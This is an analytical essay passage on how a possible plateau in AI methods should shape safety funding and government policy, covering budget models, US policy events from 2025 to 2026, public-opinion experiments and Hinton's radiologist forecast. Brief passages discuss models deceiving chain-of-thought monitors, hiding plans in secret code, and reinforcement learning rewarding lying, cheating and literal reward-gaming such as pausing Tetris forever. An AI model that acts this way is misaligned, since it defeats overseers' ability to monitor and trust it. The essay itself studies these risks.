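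Someone who believes current AI methods have a ceiling should expect the later scenarios, and so should favour slow-growing projects and feel less pressure to spend everything soon. Forethought expects safety funders to be fairly rich in the 2027 scenario because many own shares in leading AI companies, but it warns that a slump could make those shares crash. These funders would have the most money when they have the least time to use it, and could lose much of it in a plateau, when they would have time to use it well. Selling some shares early would protect funding for the slow-growing projects.

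### Research that would survive a new paradigm

The 2018 blog post *Conceptual issues in AI safety* argues that bets on present-day safety research should depend on how strong one thinks the current paradigm is. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the same idea, arguing that research on current machine learning is more likely to be useful if AGI comes soon.

Most of the field works on the assumption that current methods will lead to advanced AI. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), many safety experts expected the first human-level AI to be a larger language model with some additions, and only a handful thought it would need bigger breakthroughs. *Foom and Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) estimates that probably more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance see language models as leading smoothly to superintelligence. Byrnes instead expects a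 new paradigm that learns the way a human brain does. He says his colleagues readily admit such a change is possible but answer every other question as if it were not.

Monitoring a model's chain of thought is a good example of research tied to current methods. Researchers check the written reasoning for signs of deception and study how to keep it honest, but an AI that doesn't reason in words would leave them nothing to read. Research on secure testing would outlast current methods, because a computer system that isolates an untrusted program and limits what it can reach is useful however the program was built.

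Some safety research looks general, but its value depends on which approach succeeds current AI methods. Byrnes studies how to write a reward function, the code that scores an AI's behaviour during reinforcement learning, so that the AI cares about people for their own sake. This work would be extremely valuable if AGI is brain-like. If the next paradigm is something else, such as Marcus's hybrids, it could be less valuable than ordinary work on transformers.

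Research on current models may also transfer to other kinds of AI better than its critics expect. *Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk*, a forum post about existential risk from those other kinds, suggests that language models could translate a different system's internal activity into English. Methods for comparing two versions of a model, or for training a model to confess, might also transfer. A comment on the post points out that much alignment research assumes only that the system learns, and that the first systems of a new kind will probably contain language models as parts. The case for transfer is strongest if developers replace transformers one component at a time, and weakest if Byrnes is right.

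Cook and Corlouer offer the only estimate, a guess that 1–30% of research on today's language models would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. This is equivalent to losing 4–15% of its value every year over the 28 years from 2022. Their model assumes that research in general loses only 3% a year, so for a field that works mostly on language models, it may overstate how much value the field's work keeps. It is also wrong to assume a steady loss, because research on transformers could keep nearly all its value through a ten-year plateau and then lose most of it in the year a new paradigm arrives.

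#### Waiting for the new paradigm to appear

Byrnes thinks a funder who believes in a ceiling would be too late if they saved the money until the new paradigm arrived and researchers knew what to study. He expects the new kind of AI to look irrelevant for years, then to reach superintelligence within two years of first seeming important, and possibly within weeks. He thinks it would need so little computing power that one gaming graphics card could train it to human level. These are guesses about an algorithm that nobody has invented, and many commenters on his post found them unconvincing. Even if he is wrong and funders get three years of warning, that would be little time to train new researchers and staff new organisations.

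Cook and Corlouer's model has an optional "fire alarm", a period in which everyone knows that AGI is close and the funder can spend some of their savings. The alarm raises the chance of success by 36% if the funder spends a tenth of their money over six months, and by 56% if they spend a fifth over a year. These figures are unreliable because they depend on the units. The model raises research spending to the power 0.3 before the alarm but 0.05 after it, so counting in dollars instead of millions of dollars would make the early research 63 times as large and the late research only twice as large. This problem doesn't affect the rates in the earlier table, which assume no alarm. The low exponent seems reasonable. It means that doubling last-minute spending on research adds less than 4% to the result, which is a good argument for paying researchers before the alarm.

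### Whether current methods are unusually safe

More time before AGI may not improve safety, because AGI might then be built with less safe methods. Forethought raises the possibility that the current paradigm is "unusually safe". A model that has learned from human writing already understands what people value, so training it to act accordingly is relatively easy. This would be much harder with a system that had learned only by winning strategy games such as StarCraft. An earlier post, *Language models are a potentially safe path to human level*, argues that an agent built from a language model plans in text that people can read. The model could in principle hide its plans in a secret code, but it would have to invent the code within that text.

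Byrnes gives the fullest explanation in *Foom & Doom 2*, with a made-up example about a hard proof. A model with random weights might produce the proof with probability 10^−50. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, feedback from human judges to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems to 30%. Pretraining therefore improves the odds by 47 orders of magnitude, and all later training by about two and a half. So nearly all of the model's competence comes from imitating people, and human habits, including decent ones, come with it. A system that learned everything by reinforcement would instead get its competence from whatever earned reward. Its developers would also have to define the reward in code, and programs have often satisfied such code literally without doing what their developers intended, as when one that was supposed to avoid losing at Tetris paused the game forever.

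Byrnes also thinks the advantage is shrinking. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks favours whatever succeeds, including lying and cheating. As more of a model's ability comes from this training, the good habits it learned from human text offer less protection. Developers have greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning since 2024, and Anthropic has linked some recent incidents to flawed training environments. Current methods could therefore become much less safe even without a new paradigm, which weakens the argument for preferring them.

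Forethought still concludes that takeover risk is probably lower on longer timelines, because governments and funders would have more time to prepare and progress would probably be slower once AI starts to automate research. For the second reason, Forethought argues that if each improvement in AI is hard, AGI will take longer to arrive and will then improve more slowly. This reasoning is doubtful if a ceiling causes the delay. Researchers might be missing one idea, and progress could be very fast once somebody has it.

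A plateau followed by a new paradigm gives people more time to prepare, but the new method may be riskier. If it is k times as risky as the old one, the extra years must cut its risk by more than 1 − 1/k to leave people safer, which means more than half if the risk doubles. Suppose current methods would carry a 10% risk of takeover, a new method would carry 20%, and ten extra years of work would remove a third of that. The plateau would then raise the risk from 10% to about 13%. Nobody knows k, and the new method could be safer than current ones, since brain-like AI is only one possibility. But the extra years are unlikely to halve the new method's risk if funders support only research on transformers.

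### Splitting a budget

Imagine a funder with $1 billion who wants to divide this year's research spending between current methods and general work. Let p again be the chance that current methods have a ceiling below AGI. Research on current methods has a value of 1 per unit if they reach AGI, and 0.15 if they don't, near the middle of Cook and Corlouer's range. General research is less closely fitted to today's systems, so it has a value of 0.5 in both cases. The expected values per unit are then

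current methods: (1 − p) + 0.15p

general: 0.5

Suppose the amount of research grows with spending to the power 0.3, as in Cook and Corlouer's model. The best ratio between the two budgets is then the ratio of these values raised to the power 1/0.7. To set the yearly total, the funder uses the model's medium-difficulty rates, which are 30% when the median date for AGI is eight years away and 12% when it is eighteen years away. The funder applies the first rate to the world without a ceiling and the second to the world with one, then averages them, weighted by probability. This is a shortcut, since the best rate for a mixture of timelines need not be the average of the two.

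| | p = 0.2 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Research on current methods | $178 million | $54 million |
| General research | $86 million | $102 million |
| Saved for later years | $736 million | $844 million |

The general budget is nearly the same in both columns because a belief in a ceiling raises its share from 33% to 65% but also slows total spending. The funder could therefore commit about $90 million to general research before settling on a value for p. The value of p determines whether another $124 million goes to work on current models now or stays invested. If a new method would be twice as dangerous, the world with a ceiling has twice as much risk to reduce, but the general share rises only a little, to 37% and 74%.

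Choosing the wrong column also loses little value. For a fixed total, using the p = 0.2 shares when p is 0.8 loses about 5%, and so does the opposite mistake. Spending everything on current methods loses far more, 24% at p = 0.2 and 52% at p = 0.8. Because returns diminish so quickly in this example, funding some of each kind of research matters much more than getting p right.

A smaller funder should consider what others already pay for. Suppose others spend $95 million on current methods and $5 million on general research, in line with Byrnes's estimate of what people in the field assume, and the small funder has $10 million to add. Even at p = 0, the first extra dollar for current methods does only a quarter as much good as one for general research, and the ratio is still only about a half after the whole $10 million has gone to general research. The small funder should therefore give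 all of its money to general research at every value of p, so a better forecast would be of no use to it. It would gain more by finding out how much of the existing work would transfer to a new paradigm, because if most of it would, general research is much less neglected than it appears from the current split in spending.

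## When a plateau is believed in and does not come

A government that wrongly expects AI to stop improving may not suffer for it at first. It puts off slow work, such as hiring people who can test models and deciding which abilities would justify withholding a model. Each delay looks sensible because the government sees nothing new to prepare for.

A government that expects a plateau is likely to see testing as an obvious place to cut, because a team that has already examined this year's models has little left to do if next year's will be much the same. But with fewer testers, the government takes longer to find out that it was wrong. The mistake can last until a company demonstrates an ability that officials can't ignore, and they then have to do the postponed work in weeks, with whatever legal powers they already have. Most of the damage comes from skipping preparation. In the invented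 example, a regulator that falsely believed in a plateau lost 30 units when it could only act or wait, and nothing when it could prepare.

Events in the United States between August 2025 and June 2026 look a lot like this, but it is much harder to show that a belief about AI's limits caused them.

### GPT-5 and what officials made of it

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model a significant step towards AGI, but users were soon sharing its mistakes, including a mislabelled map of the United States. Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025) reported in the *Financial Times* article *Is AI hitting a wall?* that people in Silicon Valley were suddenly asking whether this was as good as AI would get. Marcus told them that GPT-5 had symbolised the attempt to reach AGI by scaling, and that it hadn't worked. LeCun, then at Meta, saw diminishing returns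 from models trained only on text but no ceiling for deep learning in general.

Executives also became quieter about AGI. Altman wrote in January that OpenAI knew how to build it, but by the summer he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term" (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Goldman that executives were doing this to avoid regulation.

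Much of the disappointment concerned the product, not the state of the technology. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* blames tight usage limits, an unpopular change of personality, and a fault in the router, the software that chooses which model answers a question. People also expected a new GPT number to mean a much bigger model, and this one wasn't. *GPT-5*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes Altman as saying that chips were scarce and that OpenAI had chosen to make a model that was cheap to run. On METR's chart of task lengths, GPT-5 was exactly on the existing trend. Investors weren't worried, and Nvidia's shares stayed close to their record high.

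On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the whole post. Sacks argued that if a leading model could rapidly improve itself, its owner would leave every rival behind. Instead, he wrote, the best models had similar scores and companies kept overtaking one another. He called both AGI and predictions of enormous job losses overhyped. He still praised strong improvements in quality and price, and allowed that the situation could change.

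Sacks was therefore denying a rapid take-off, which is a much weaker position than claiming a plateau. His evidence doesn't bear on a plateau, because five companies can have similar models while all five improve quickly. It is only modest evidence against a take-off, since it shows that none had begun by August 2025.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Whether that was reasonable depends on what "imminent" means. One disappointing model is fair evidence against AGI within a year, but very weak evidence against AGI within five.

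*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027 and soon kills everyone. Marcus writes in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan felt misled again when a co-author moved the date back. But a later date does not refute the scenario, and by November 2026 the group behind it thought AI might well be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

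Transformer warned within about a week of the launch that policymakers were likely to pick up the story of a slowdown and see less urgency in preparing for advanced AI. It suggested that the worst consequence might be officials like Sacks having "a false sense of security".

### Twelve weeks in 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a four-page framework for AI legislation with 27 recommendations. Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, wrote it, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). The recommendations were not binding, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains. They were mainly meant to persuade Congress to override burdensome state laws and create a "minimally burdensome" national standard, a phrase quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress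 To Override State AI Laws* (2026).

Eighteen days later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model extraordinarily good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic itself chose to limit access to selected companies, so that they could repair their systems first. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026) reports that within three days Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell had called in finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks, and that the administration met Amodei on 17 April.

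By early May the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from roughly 50 companies to 120. Officials were also discussing a formal government review of new models before release, an idea they had mocked when the Biden administration pursued it. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

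A draft executive order leaked on 22 May, and the White House shelved it. On 2 June Trump signed a nearly identical text (Pompilio, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026). The order set up classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a period for government review before release (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). Participation was voluntary, and the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing (Tech Policy Press, *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*).

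Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department did something very like licensing anyway. It restricted exports of Mythos and of Fable 5, a public model that Anthropic had derived from Mythos, and Anthropic had to suspend access to both. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June in return for Anthropic's promise to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious use (Rinehart 2026, *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*). The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI then released in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

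### Did the forecast cause the policy?

The best evidence that belief in a plateau influenced policy comes from people who were watching Washington in August 2025. Heikkilä and colleagues wrote that suspicions of a slowdown were already starting to affect trade and technology policy. Keegan McBride, an adviser at the Tony Blair Institute, told them that the administration was interested in selling American AI abroad probably because it had a different view of how likely a sudden take-off was. Zvi quotes Dave Kasten as saying that many people in Washington who barely used AI had asked him what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure.

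The order of events after the launch also fits. Sacks dismissed AGI, then helped write a framework with few safeguards, and the government changed its approach once a model's abilities became clear. But the policy predates GPT-5, as these dates show. Most of them come from Platformer, and the Action Plan's date comes from CSET.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order that told developers to test models and share the results before release |
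| 23 January 2025 | A new order effectively ends the testing requirements |
| February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance tells a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" will not win the AI future |
| June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
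| 20 March 2026 | The White House publishes its legislative framework |

The reaction to GPT-5 can't have caused anything above it in the table, including the end of the testing requirements. It probably didn't cause the deal to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China either. Trump reached it within about a week of the launch, which is very little time for disappointment with a model to change trade policy. Zvi, who was alarmed by the talk of failure, still concluded that GPT-5 was only "the latest talking point" for people who had already made up their minds.

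They had other reasons to want light regulation, which would have applied however fast AI was improving and are enough to explain the policy. GZERO Media attributes Washington's resistance to regulation to the race with China. In January 2026 Sacks was warning that America could lose that race because of pessimism, according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Krishnan defined winning in commercial terms, saying "the metric is market share". Sacks also had a background in the industry, and his investment firm moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he became an adviser, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*. He had long accused AI companies of spreading fear so that they could write the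 rules.

One way to separate belief from motive is to look at what people did after Mythos. Sacks still opposed restrictions. When the government restricted models in June, he objected that the country was abandoning its strategy for winning the race "at our peril". If he had opposed restrictions mainly because he expected little of AI, Mythos should have weakened his opposition.

Other officials did change course, even though the race with China and a dislike of regulation were both still present in April. That suggests beliefs about AI mattered to some of them. But Mythos changed their beliefs about what AI could already do, which is different from whether it would keep improving. The people in charge had also changed. Sacks's term ended within days of the framework's publication, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes influence passing to Bessent, Commerce Secretary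 Howard Lutnick and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who had not usually handled AI policy. Voters were also turning against AI and data centres, which would have pushed the administration the same way.

It is also unclear whether many politicians believed in a plateau. Scherer complains in *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* that policymakers of every party assume AI will transform the economy. Most likely, talk of a slowdown only made an existing policy easier to defend and harder to oppose from August to April.

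### What a better forecast would have changed

It was easy to form an accurate belief in August 2025 by extending METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. GPT-5 was at three hours, and eight more months of growth gives about 7 hours at the slower doubling time and about 15 at the faster one. Mythos managed at least 16. Someone who continued the faster trend would have been almost right, although they couldn't have told from task length that the first alarming ability would be hacking.

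Officials who took that line seriously could have used the eight months to make access agreements with developers. Three companies agreed within a month of Mythos, so the negotiations could have been short. They could also have built the classified tests and written down which results would lead them to ask for a delay. A new statute would have been less likely, because Congress had already heard years of warnings about dangerous models without passing a law.

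Even the March 2026 framework recommended that agencies have the technical capacity to understand leading models. When GZERO Media wrote about Mythos a month later, the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency still had no access to it. Belief in rapid progress might have made this recommendation urgent, but it probably would not have changed the administration's views on state laws or chip exports, which had more to do with business and China.

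People who prefer to respond to demonstrated abilities can point out that the government warned the banks in three days and produced an order in eight weeks. Nobody has shown that the delay led to a disaster. An early law might also have been bad, since lawmakers in 2025 would quite likely have chosen a fixed compute threshold.

But the government had time to respond mainly because Anthropic held Mythos back, which no law required. If the first model with this ability had been an open one, officials would have had nothing to delay. They also relied on America's lead, which Epoch AI estimated in April at about seven months. By the end of June, according to Axios, two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American ones on cybersecurity. A government needs a forecast, or at least preparations, unless it can count on the first company to reach a dangerous ability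 being careful and well ahead of the others.

### What the late response cost

Critics who agree on little else dislike how the government improvised. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which favours regulation, objected that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no threshold for when to block one. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request about Mythos, and the government's only leverage was the threat of a worse relationship. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

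Rinehart, who is far more sceptical of regulation, similarly complains that companies remain formally free to release models but in practice have to meet standards that officials devise in secret, with less and less room to contest a decision. Platformer also warns that an administration with this much discretion could block models whose political slant it dislikes or demand favours from their makers.

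Businesses complained about uncertainty. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that government-controlled delays were "hugely bearish" for investors, who may value AI companies less if officials can delay their best products. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supports clear regulation but finds it hard to build anything when the rules keep changing. Customers of Fable 5 lost access to it for up to 18 days.

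Others thought the government had done too little. Senator Bernie Sanders welcomed Trump's admission that AI poses a real threat but said the June order "does almost nothing to protect Americans" because it is voluntary. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, said companies can't be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily. California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models* quotes both.

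The haste showed inside the government too. The administration had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models, so in the spring some officials were removing those models from agencies while others were trying to get agencies access to Mythos. In June Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, disagreed about who should lead the response. Krishnan was about to leave, as was Cairncross's head of policy, and both would take technical knowledge with them.

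Only some of this resulted from a wrong forecast. The dispute with Anthropic began over something else, and ministers compete for influence under any policy. The lack of thresholds and legal authority is easier to attribute to late preparation, though an administration that opposed regulation might have lacked both even if it had expected Mythos. Nobody has estimated the total harm, so it can't be compared with the burden that rules would have imposed if they had been in place since 2025.

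### Whether talk of a dead end makes people relax

There is little evidence that sceptics make the public complacent. In the closest experiment, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060 respectively, and the fourth read no date. Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job losses, or support for a universal basic income, retraining or limits on automation, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025).

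Together, the three forecasts made people more worried about unemployment than the fourth group was, but no more supportive of any policy. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that, individually, only the forecast with the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more credible. With about 610 people in each group, an experiment like this would usually detect a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, so a large effect is unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a small one.

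If moving the date by 34 years makes so little difference, a claim that AI has stalled may not make much difference either. That is only a guess, because nobody in the experiment read that progress would stop. The experiment also dealt only with jobs, and people might react differently to news about cyberattacks.

Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) tested something closer to reassurance. They gave randomly chosen people in the United States and Germany scientific information about how automation is likely to affect the labour market, and this reduced their concerns. Its effect on the policies they wanted went in opposite directions depending on what they had believed beforehand, so reassuring people doesn't reliably make them want less from the government. The information was about jobs, not the limits of AI, so the study only partly supports the complacency argument.

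Concern about AI can rise fast. In September 2026, a warning from a junior Anthropic employee that AI could end humanity drew 142 million views on X within days, and many members of Congress called for new rules, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei and others had given similar warnings for years with much less effect. The forum post *The biggest fallout from GPT-5's botched launch* argues that policymakers swing between concern and complacency with each release, but the increases in concern are much better documented than the decreases.

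There is almost no evidence about officials, whose beliefs matter most here. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023 and knew of only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on the subject. Their survey ended long before GPT-5. The other evidence is anecdotes like Kasten's, from people who already feared that officials would relax. Researchers could give some legislative staff an article saying that AI progress has stalled and others METR's chart, then ask both groups to divide a fixed budget between testing AI models and other work. Budgets would be a better measure than worry, because Menon and Zhang found that people can become more worried without wanting different policies.

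## When rapid progress is expected and does not come

When a government wrongly expects rapid progress, the mistake does harm straight away. Ministers commit money and electricity to data centres, officials write rules for systems that nobody has built, and problems with existing software go unaddressed because something more important seems to be coming. If nothing happens by the predicted date, whoever gave the warning will find it harder to be taken seriously next time.

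AI built with current methods is still improving, so there is no complete example of this error yet. The closest examples involve older kinds of AI, or people who were roughly right about what AI would be able to do but wrong about how quickly people would use it. Mistakes about adoption can be just as harmful as mistakes about ability, but only the latter are relevant to the limits of AI methods. People often confuse the two.

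### AGI as a reason for everything

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments". If AGI will solve every other problem, building it takes priority over every other use of money. The institute's main example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed the harm AI does to the climate, arguing that people aren't set up to solve climate change anyway. On this reasoning, AGI has the best chance of solving it, so the world needs more data centres.

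Suppose a data centre does 1 unit of climate damage and AGI would prevent 1,000. Building the data centre is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of such an AGI by more than 0.1 percentage points, which people can debate using evidence. But if AGI's benefit is unlimited, any increase is enough, and no evidence about AI or about cheaper ways to cut emissions could change the answer.

The institute says this also gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands" while existing AI affects their citizens. It worries that officials will see no need to fund science if they expect AGI to do the research soon, and that technologists will overrule nurses and parents on how hospitals and schools use AI.

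The evidence that belief in AGI caused government inaction is weak. White House advisers who called imminent AGI overhyped in August 2025 still wanted light regulation. If officials choose the same policy whether or not they expect AGI, their forecast probably isn't the main reason for it.

There is better evidence that governments can waste money on a forecast. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised general advances in AI and new military capabilities. The AI Now Institute calls it a universally acknowledged failure and notes that it relied on more computing power and data, as AI companies do today. The comparison is less convincing now because scaling has worked far better this time. The institute also cites scholars who think large models can only remix what people have created, a view that is hard to reconcile with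 the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But its political argument doesn't require AI to be weak. Nurses, for example, have good reason to want a say in how their hospital uses AI even if the AI is excellent.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a case that depends much less on doubts about AI's abilities. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products, each of which takes its own time. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because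 companies had to test them safely on real roads.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, however fast the methods improve. They are not predicting a plateau. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warned that anyone drawn to their view by disappointment with GPT-5 may have misunderstood it.

They favour resilience over nonproliferation, their term for limiting who may have powerful AI. Resilience means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so they would rather improve email filters and browsers than restrict the model. They also think nonproliferation would fail, because many organisations know how to build capable models and governments would need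 increasingly harsh measures to stop them as training gets cheaper. They add that if nonproliferation left only a few companies supplying AI to everyone, a flaw in one model would affect a huge number of products.

They reject cost-benefit calculations that use probabilities of catastrophe, because nobody has a record of similar events or a precise model to base the probabilities on. This is a fair objection to any exact figure, but a regulator who refuses to state a probability still has to choose. Often the regulator needs to judge only whether a plateau is more or less likely than some break-even point, such as the 87.5% in the earlier example.

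They propose looking for robust policies instead. They sort resilience measures into four groups and expect three to help whatever happens. These three include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. The fourth group, which includes releasing open models, would help if AI is normal technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course, but this is a weak safeguard because nobody can recall an open model once it has been released.

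#### What they changed in 2026

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare and that restricting access might help in the short run, but they estimated that restrictions could gain a few months at most. They also conceded that schools, hospitals and power grids face real danger from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and that governments have done little to make them more resilient.

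In July, Narayanan (2026) added in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance because AI starts to improve itself. In November, he and Kapoor founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced. Their main claim is still that people and organisations set the pace at which AI transforms society.

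The May essay also acknowledges that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. This is a serious problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's approach, because attackers can use a new ability as soon as it exists, while hospitals and schools adopt new defences as slowly as anything else. Short restrictions are more valuable in this case than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest, if defenders use the time to put defences in place.

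Their warning about rules based on harms that haven't happened yet is better supported. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption.

### The advice to stop training radiologists

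In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, 2026). Even if he was right about AI's ability, his advice made sense only if hospitals would also replace their radiologists with AI.

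Hospitals now want more radiologists than they can find. The number working in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and in May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) puts their average income at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Demand has grown partly because Americans are getting older and more of them have health insurance.

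A recent headline about the forecast mentions a shortage of 600 workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. But Jones (2026) explains in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that these are the technologists who carry out the scans, and Hinton's advice wasn't about them.

#### Whether anyone followed it

American radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025 and 1,241 in 2026. According to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026), the share of places filled fell from 98.4% to 97.6%, but the number of new trainees still rose by about 20 because there were more places.

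*Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* (2020) reports a survey of 101 medical students in São Paulo. Of the 26 who had considered radiology, 11 had given up the idea because of AI. In *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2023), 10% of 281 students said AI would change their choice of specialty and 34% said it might. Both surveys measured intentions, and the effect of Hinton's remark can't be separated from that of everything else students had heard about AI.

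The figures in Marit Health's *The Radiology Shortage AI Was Supposed to Prevent* suggest that Hinton's forecast did not cause the shortage, although the article claims it did. In 2015, the year before Hinton made it, the share of American medical students applying to radiology was at its lowest in 25 years. Congress had frozen the number of training places funded by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, in 1997 and did little to raise the limit until 2021. Only six of the first 200 new places went to diagnostic radiology.

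If the country had followed the advice and stopped training radiologists for five years from 2017, it would have ended up about 5,000 short, since it was training roughly 1,000 a year. Training takes around five years after medical school, so hospitals would have noticed the loss only in 2022, and the first replacements would have taken another five years to train.

#### What he got right

Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. He was partly right about image analysis. By 2017 a model could detect pneumonia on a standard set of X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But the accuracy of such tools can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that didn't supply the original data.

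HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports stronger evidence from a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read each scan without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same.

That trial tested AI as an assistant. *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* (Russo, 2026) describes a direct comparison, in which an American hospital network ran AI on 3,856 brain scans without showing radiologists its results. The AI found more of the aneurysms (84.6%, compared with 71.8% for the radiologists), but a smaller share of its findings was correct (78.2%, compared with 92.7%). Experts reviewed only the scans on which the two disagreed, so aneurysms that both missed went uncounted, and both detection rates are probably a little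 too high.

On the 50 difficult scans in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), radiologists were right 83% of the time and the best general-purpose model, GPT-5, was right 30% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then. Hinton was too optimistic about the date and about how many kinds of scan AI would master, but these results don't suggest a ceiling on how well AI can read scans.

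#### Why hospitals kept their radiologists

The obstacles to replacing radiologists are mostly legal and practical. American regulators demand far more evidence for software that works without a doctor, malpractice insurers often won't cover it, and Medicare pays only if a licensed physician makes the final reading.

A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI took over all of that, the other 64% of their work would have to grow by 56% to keep every radiologist busy. Marit Health cites a study of 167 practices in which the number of scans grew by 4.6% a year. If the other work grew at the same rate, it would increase by 56% in about ten years. A reader of Works in Progress objects that the 2012 study counted procedures that many radiologists never perform, as well as meals. If interpretation takes 60% of a typical radiologist's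 time, the other work would need about 20 years at that rate to grow enough to keep every radiologist busy.

Radiologist employment could still fall if the rules change. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" right now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* (2026) quotes him and disputes his view.

Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms showed promise in early trials. American regulators approved it in 1998, and in 2001 Medicare began paying radiologists $7 extra per scan for using it. By 2010 radiologists were using it on 74% of mammograms, which made it look like a success. But a large study found that clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies without finding any more cancer. Medicare kept paying extra until 2018.

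### What investors could lose

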